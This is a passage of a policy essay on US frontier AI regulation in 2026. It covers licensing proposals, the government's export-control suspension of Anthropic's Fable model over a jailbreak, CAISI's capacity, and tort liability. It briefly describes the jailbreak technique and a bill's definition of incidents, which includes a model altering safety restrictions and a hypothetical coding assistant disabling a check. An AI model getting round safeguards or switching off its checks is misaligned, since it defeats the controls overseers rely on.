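Loesel instead proposes voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release. This would avoid most of the delay and much of the political leverage. But a developer can refuse, and the developer most likely to refuse may be the one whose model most needs testing. The lack of a licensing law also doesn't prevent political pressure, as the federal release controls of June 2026 showed.

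### Who asked for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed the kind of licensing that critics oppose. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

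In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, non-profits and AI companies, was more tentative. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with some way to enforce compliance. The options for enforcement included licensing and giving a supervisory authority the power to penalise developers. Howard was right that the paper presented licensing as an option, but it also discussed the drawbacks.

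The Center for AI Policy's bill followed in April 2024 and was the most far-reaching. None of these plans became law. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had also failed by June 2026, while modest ones that followed industry practice had passed.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

Amodei's essay is the most strongly worded of the main 2026 proposals. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party, with the government able to "block or deter" models with unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He adds that stricter rules may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Critics who expect modest rules to become stricter can fairly cite that passage.

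The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder. A company would test its models and regularly hire an independent evaluator to check its risk assessment, but it would not have to apply for permission to release them. A government agency could act if the company failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek a fine or stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

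Anthropic offered several ways to limit this power. Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. These limits answer much of the political objection but don't fully answer the objection about queues, because an evaluator who complained of too little time could give the agency grounds to delay the company's next model. Anthropic admits that a mature industry of evaluators doesn't yet exist.

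The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker still. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the version leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model.

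Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. It would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

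In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a DMV for AI models. Two months later, Anthropic's own bill turned out to give officials very little power to hold a model back. Sacks couldn't have known this when he made the charge, but anyone who repeats it now should take the bill into account.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the government more power. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes binding standards for developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test models and inspect the companies' safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The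 system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Developers wouldn't need permission for each release, but ARI says that development or deployment should stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. An examiner with doubts could then hold back a model for as long as the dispute lasted. Unless Congress set a deadline for resolving such disputes, this could work almost like a licence.

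The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very expensive models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, but it would not regulate their release. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, with the Republican Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its models. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

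The bill defines an incident broadly enough to include a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing safety restrictions without authorisation. A coding assistant that switched off a check to finish its task might qualify. The order has to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over something minor, but the secretary makes that judgement first. A better criticism of this bill than calling it a licence comes from Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), who object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that bills of this kind leave dangerously unclear who decides, what they shut off and when.

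| Proposal | Approval before release? | Who tests? | Who can block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 2023 | Yes, above a capability level | Developer and independent auditors | A new agency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Yes, through a company licence | Developer, subject to audits | An independent oversight body |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Possibly; licensing is one option | Developer and outside experts | A licensing or supervisory authority |
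| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Yes, with four kinds of permit | Developer; the agency can require outside audits | A new agency |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | No | Developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| ARI's blueprint, August 2026 | No, but binding standards apply | Government examiners, later joined by private ones | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
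| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | No | Developer and registered evaluators | A court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No | No testing rule | Homeland Security, after an incident |

### Cars, aircraft and drugs

The United States doesn't regulate cars, aeroplanes and drugs in the same way, though Amodei compares frontier AI to all three as if it did. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The government tests some vehicles and can order a recall, but it doesn't approve each new model before sale. State DMVs don't decide which cars a company may build either, so the system in Sacks's joke is milder than the one he fears.

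The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and this often takes years. Supporters of licensing can point out that flying is very safe and that the industry still makes money. But aircraft designs change slowly, and engineers can use decades of crash investigations to decide what to test, while AI testers have far less evidence to work from.

Aviation also shows why it matters who does the testing. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Certification had missed a fatal flaw, and the FAA had to use a separate power, an emergency order, to ground the plane after the second crash. This supports Bullock's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they check, and it is a reason not to rely on a licence alone.

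The critics' favourite comparison is with drug approval, and Amodei partly supports their case. He writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that without reform a flood of drugs discovered with AI will overload it. A process even close to that long would be absurd for AI models, which can become outdated within a year. But most of those years are spent on clinical trials, and the regulator's final review usually takes less than one. AI tests can be much quicker than clinical trials because they don't involve waiting for patients to recover or fall ill.

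The deeper problem with the comparison is Howard's point about general-purpose tools. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions and weighs its benefits for patients with those conditions against its side effects. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and help plan a crime, so a regulator has no single use to judge. Amodei partly avoids this problem by limiting the tests to four dangers. A regulator could then leave the model's ordinary faults to customers and courts.

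### When "licensing" is a fair description

Altman's 2023 proposal, the Hawley–Blumenthal framework and the Center for AI Policy's bill can fairly be called licensing because they would all have required official approval in advance, though the Hawley–Blumenthal framework would have licensed companies rather than individual models. It is also fair to call a registration system licensing if officials refuse to accept the paperwork until they approve of the product, as Loesel says happened in China.

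The objection to licensing doesn't apply to the AI Kill Switch Act or Anthropic's leaked bill, which would let a company release a model unless the government steps in. It doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement either. That bill would license the private organisations that assess the largest developers, so an organisation applying for a licence could complain of a gatekeeper, but the assessor would hold the licence, not the developer. Anthropic's June framework isn't a licensing system either, although Amodei's comparison with the FAA could suggest that it is. ARI's blueprint is the hardest to classify, and whether it became a licensing system would depend on how long an examiner could keep a dispute open.

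## What happened when the Trump administration held back models in 2026?

Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI, but between April and August 2026 the Trump administration came close to running a licensing system anyway. The tech right had warned for years about officials who could stop a model from reaching the public, and some of its allies were now officials with that power.

### From Mythos to the executive order

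In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. The company offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. Krishnan, then at the White House, recalled on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that the administration heard about the model a week or two before the programme's launch.

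By the start of May the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials worried about the model falling into the wrong hands, and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve new customers as well as the government. Anthropic could have refused, because no law let officials enforce the request, but refusing would have made a bad relationship worse. Ball called this private request, made weeks before the government used any legal power, "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

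Officials disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI" that would formally license models, but the administration backed away from the idea. On 21 May it withdrew a draft executive order, reportedly because Trump feared it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would have asked developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release. The final version reduced this to 30 days.

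Trump signed that version on 2 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

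The order also states that nothing in "this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording limits only the section on frontier models. A later clause, which most executive orders include, preserves the powers agencies already have by law. So the order created no power to license models, but it left in place the Commerce Department's existing power to require export licences, which the department used ten days later.

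### How an export rule switched off a domestic product

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Within days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

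At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main instruction, which required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before making either model available to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person".

Three features of export law made this possible. The regulations cover technology as well as goods. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment a new rule normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used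 such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The letter's restriction on foreigners applied even inside the United States, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle could not use Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

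The legal basis for this is shaky. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights. The department explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release of technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, to cover everyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident.

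Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's case more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's advice on building a cyber weapon might count. But that argument supports controls on dangerous answers much better than it supports a ban on all use of the model, including for recipes and tax returns. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the law did not already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

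### The dispute over the jailbreak

Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak made Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the government then acted "reluctantly".

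In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested other models on the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw. All of them, including the older and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

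Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it is a specific claim that Amazon or the government could test, and it deserves more weight than a general assertion of danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other agencies had conducted a review, because such letters don't require one. Publishing even part of the evaluation would have helped outsiders judge who was right.

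### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

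In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

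Lutnick's letter ending the controls reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters. Those commitments look very much like licence conditions, except that one company had negotiated them in private while its best product was off the market.

OpenAI faced milder restrictions. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to government-approved partners, about 20 of them according to The Next Web (2026). The administration cleared a broad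 launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

No legal order backed this request. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic letter, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole reason it agreed. But by late June it knew what could happen if it refused. The following month, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

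The framework Trump ordered in June was reportedly ready in early August. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, reports that the administration declined to publish it. Officials may have good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them can help attackers and lets developers train models to pass them. Those reasons don't apply to deadlines, the grounds for refusing a release or the way to contest a decision.

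### Reactions on the tech right

Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, compared the episode to events in a hypothetical country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company that has long asked for stricter rules releases a promising but dangerous medicine without using the government's voluntary safety review. A few patients are hospitalised, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks the country goes from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict. Ball blamed both sides, describing Anthropic's staff as literal-minded and obstinate, but he complained mainly about secrecy. He could find no text to analyse, and it wasn't clear who in the government had objected, how serious the jailbreak was or why Anthropic had kept the model up. Around the same time, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban*, he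 complained on X that AI had become a licensed product whose requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

His next essay, *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, was about money. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, Ball made the familiar complaint that delay shortens a new model's already brief lead over its competitors. He added that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

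The argument about data centres is strongest against lasting restrictions. A 12-day limited launch doesn't shrink the world market, although investors who expected such delays to become longer and more frequent might build fewer data centres. Ball was also about to join OpenAI, whose launch was on hold at the time.

Krishnan defended the administration and denied that it had changed course. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. He said an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would never exist under Trump. On *Law, disrupted* in late July, he described the policy as a request for a "heads up". He argued that a water treatment plant in Indiana can't afford the best security staff, so the people who protect such places should see a powerful hacking model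 a few days before attackers do.

This is a sensible case for early access and even short delays, but it depends on using "licensing" to mean a large bureaucracy with months of paperwork. Lutnick's letter had required Anthropic to apply for a licence. Six weeks after the government blocked a release, the host asked whether it could do so, and Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot", saying companies and officials were cooperating so well.

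Sacks's position is less clear, because he supported the June order and then, in August, attacked Amodei for wanting a DMV for AI. These positions are consistent if he accepts an emergency power to deal with a known flaw but rejects routine approval of every model. GPT-5.6 fits neither category, because officials held it back before launch over its capabilities. In July Sacks also saw merit in a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Sacks preferred this to direct government regulation.

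Other opponents of regulation broke with the administration. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates of chips with serial numbers. The newsletter Out of Control had warned against the agency Hassett proposed, but its *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* considered the June order worse. It nevertheless asked Congress for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures, close to what Anthropic was asking for.

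### Trump's statements in the autumn

President Trump's public statements did not settle the policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

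These remarks are less contradictory than they sound, because a president can oppose binding rules and still want officials to intervene when a model worries them. The administration did roughly that in June. This may be the least predictable combination for developers, because nothing Trump said in the autumn indicated which model would be next or what its developer could do to avoid intervention.

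### Too much government or too little law?

Critics of licensing can cite the events of June as proof of their fears. A cabinet secretary used a private letter and a doubtful reading of the law to shut down a product. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, Anthropic, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Center for American Progress, which is not an ally of the tech right, worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The treatment of OpenAI suggests that the model's capabilities mattered as well as the administration's grudge against Anthropic, though OpenAI only had to narrow access to its model, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

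Safety advocates blame the lack of a statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that dangerous models probably need government oversight and that licensing might be necessary, but called this decision entirely arbitrary, with no formal testing or agreed threshold behind it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

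The two sides mostly agree about what went wrong in June but disagree about whether a law would restrain officials or give them another power to use against companies. Statutory criteria would have helped Anthropic, which could have argued in court that much weaker models did the same thing as Fable. With a deadline, its customers would have known how long they might have to wait. But if a licensing law left export controls unchanged, the Commerce Department could send the same letter to a company that already had its licence. Congress would have to limit the department's export-control power as well as define the new licensing power.

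Approval before release might not have prevented the crisis either. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An agency relying on those tests would probably have approved the model, and Amazon would still have found its jailbreak a few days later. Any licensing law therefore needs a rule for flaws found after release, including how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that treated every jailbreak as grounds for recall could take every frontier model off the market.

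Opponents of licensing can't use the June reviews to show how slow a statutory agency would be. Both companies got their models cleared in less than three weeks, but they had the attention of cabinet secretaries and most of the relevant officials in Washington. An agency with thirty models to review and a limited staff might take far longer, or it might be faster because it had a routine.

The benefits are even harder to judge. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could get the same help from weaker models while Fable was offline, and defenders lost a useful tool for 19 days. The delay may still have been justified if the government had classified evidence of a greater danger.

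## Can courts and existing agencies do the work of a new regulator?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Fable off the market using powers it already had. Critics on the tech right argue that a dedicated AI agency would make things worse, and that courts and existing enforcers can deal with most of the harm AI does.

### The case against a dedicated agency

Ball (2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote before joining the White House. He looks at the incentives officials, lobbyists and politicians would have, whatever the agency's founders intended. Staff who know less than the companies they oversee tend to defer to them. Other industries would lobby the agency too. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and a single regulator would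 give them one place to slow it down. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule that a licensed lawyer must check every legal document an AI drafts. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts.

He also doubts that an agency could do the job well. Governments adopt new technology slowly, which would hamper an agency that had to use AI to oversee AI. Congress also underfunds agencies whose work it supports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, had support from both parties in 2025 but was short of money and used outdated computers.

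The complaint that officials lack expertise is weaker. Ball grants that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people despite government pay scales. He also says any overseer, public or private, would be overseeing a technology that even its makers don't fully understand.

The chip controls are an example of how an agency's remit grows. They began in October 2022 as narrow limits on sales to China. Buyers found ways round them, and by January 2025 the Biden administration was trying to regulate the spread of advanced chips and models across the whole world. The Fable order stretched export powers further. But this happened at an existing agency, so refusing to create a new one doesn't prevent such growth. A new agency with narrow powers might be easier to restrain than an old one with broad powers.

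An agency can also outlast its purpose. Ball argues that nobody can predict what rules advanced AI will need once society has adjusted to it, and that those rules may be lighter than the ones needed now. That is a good reason to give a new agency an expiry date, such as the nine-year limit in ARI's blueprint.

### Which proposals would create a new body?

Most of the leading proposals of 2023 and 2024 would have created a new regulator. Those of 2026 more often enlarge CAISI or give existing departments new duties. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would both make CAISI permanent.

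| Who would do the work? | Proposals |
|---|---|
| A new government body | Altman's testimony (2023); Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023); Center for AI Policy bill (2024); California's SB 1047 (2024); Ball's private-governance plan (2025) |
| A permanent, larger CAISI | Obernolte's bill (2026); OpenAI's blueprint (2026) |
| Existing departments | California's SB 53 (2025); AI Kill Switch Act (2026); Anthropic's leaked bill (2026) |

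Under SB 53, for instance, developers report incidents to California's emergency services office, and the state attorney general can sue those who break the law. ARI's blueprint is harder to classify. It needs a corps of government examiners, so the worries about money and expertise apply whether Congress puts the examiners in an existing agency or a new one.

### What CAISI can do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, and it can't block a release.

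CAISI is also very small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, about what Anthropic was earning every 80 minutes in August. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

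The centre has been losing its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

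Ball's prediction about funding looks right so far. But Congress could multiply CAISI's budget by ten for $90 million a year, so the small budget is a weak argument that government can't do the work. The White House's growing role is more worrying, because extra money wouldn't make CAISI more independent.

OpenAI's plan is meant to avoid both a weak agency and a gatekeeper. Once CAISI had enough staff and computing power, developers would have to let it test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a launch, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline rule addresses Sacks's complaint about queues, but it also means that dangerous models could be released untested if Congress underfunded CAISI, and OpenAI would be among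 the companies that benefited.

### What a victim has to prove

Sacks would rather rely on liability and market pressure, which he thinks already discipline developers. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his objection to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases. He was open to transparency and auditing standards as well as liability, as long as the auditors were truly independent.

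Market pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm. A bank will stop paying for a model that leaks its data, but it has little commercial reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger make a virus.

Sacks's word "supersedes" also needs a qualification, because a regulator's approval doesn't always block lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims about its safety, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over the warning label on an approved drug. Congress could create an AI regulator and state in the same law that victims can still sue.

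In a negligence case, the victim has to prove four things.

1. Duty. The developer had to take reasonable care to protect people like the victim. Lawfare explains that companies owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with them.

2. Breach. The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If a $2 million filter would remove a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, it is worth $10 million, and leaving it out looks negligent.

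3. Causation. The victim would have escaped the harm if the developer had taken proper care, and the harm was a foreseeable result.

4. Damages. The victim suffered a loss that a court can put a price on.

In a product liability case, the victim must prove a defect instead of a breach of duty. When the alleged defect is in the design, American courts often ask whether the product's risks outweighed its usefulness. Ball's essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls this test closer to negligence than to strict liability. Most complaints about AI concern design, so product liability may demand less of developers than its name suggests.

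True strict liability makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, as the owner of a tiger must in many places. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the idea was gaining support in October, and warns that it could discourage open-source development. Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on entity-based regulation, prefers negligence because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for the harm its model did to those people but would get no credit for the benefits.

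Courts also don't have to accept common industry practice as good enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that they ask what is reasonable, so a voluntary NIST standard can count against a company that ignored it. Transparency laws could help victims in the same way, because a developer's failure to follow its published safety plan would be useful evidence of breach. Liability and light regulation therefore work better together than Sacks implies by presenting them as a choice.

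### A chatbot and one user

Megan Garcia's case against Character.ai shows what courts can do. The company let people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Garcia sued in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

The four steps fit a case like this fairly well. The company plainly owed its young users some care. Garcia's lawyers could point to safer designs, such as age limits and warnings. Causation was harder to prove, because a suicide can have many causes, but the chat logs recorded what the bot had said. American courts also have long experience setting damages for a death.

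Character.ai settled her case and four others in early 2026. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that by then the company had added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. No new AI agency had to order these changes. But they came after the deaths, and the settlements left no final ruling for other courts to follow. Ball notes that very few tort cases reach trial.

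Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, with between $50 million and $100 million in assets. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasises how much cash the business was burning, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only cause. Families who haven't settled may now have to compete with other creditors.

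Existing officials have also stepped in. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They haven't yet objected to a sale, but they have reserved the right to.

### An attack that costs more than the company is worth

In the second case, which is hypothetical, a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack the power grid, and the blackout does $500 billion of damage. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a large AI-related incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

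Victims would struggle to prove causation. Courts sometimes hold that a criminal's decision breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer that had published warnings about such attacks would find it hard to argue that this one was unforeseeable. But it could argue that the gang would have succeeded with another model, as Anthropic argued about Fable in June. If the gang ran an open-weight model on its own computers, investigators might never learn which one it used.

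Damages would also be hard to recover. American courts generally don't let people sue for negligence over purely financial losses, so a factory that lost a week's production but suffered no physical damage would probably get nothing.

Even if every claim succeeded, the developer couldn't pay in full. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. This weakens deterrence even before an attack. Better safeguards that removed a 1% chance of the $500 billion loss would be worth $5 billion to society. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than $50 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to spend at most $500 million on them.

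Insurance can close part of this gap. An insurer might inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they were poor. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI disasters. They also rely on their customers not all having losses at once, and one flaw in a popular model could hit thousands of them on the same day. Ball writes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to find or afford cover. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It required operators to carry insurance and capped their liability, but reactors still needed a licence.

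Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. The host of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) pointed out to him that if AI destroys the world, it is too late to sue. Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. If a model caused $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $500 billion blackout, a court could add $500 million in punitive damages.

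This would restore much of the missing incentive if smaller accidents come first. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100. Weil still thinks liability should have a leading role because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. They have the better case for the blackout, since a regulator can require safeguards regardless of what the company is worth.

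From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised liability rules will treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, as Constantin notes. Victims will still have to show that the software was defective and caused their loss, but not that the company was careless. The rules compensate individuals, not businesses, so they would help a family like Garcia's much more than the factory in the blackout. The AI Act applies as well, so Europe is not using liability as a substitute for regulation.

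### Ball's private regulators

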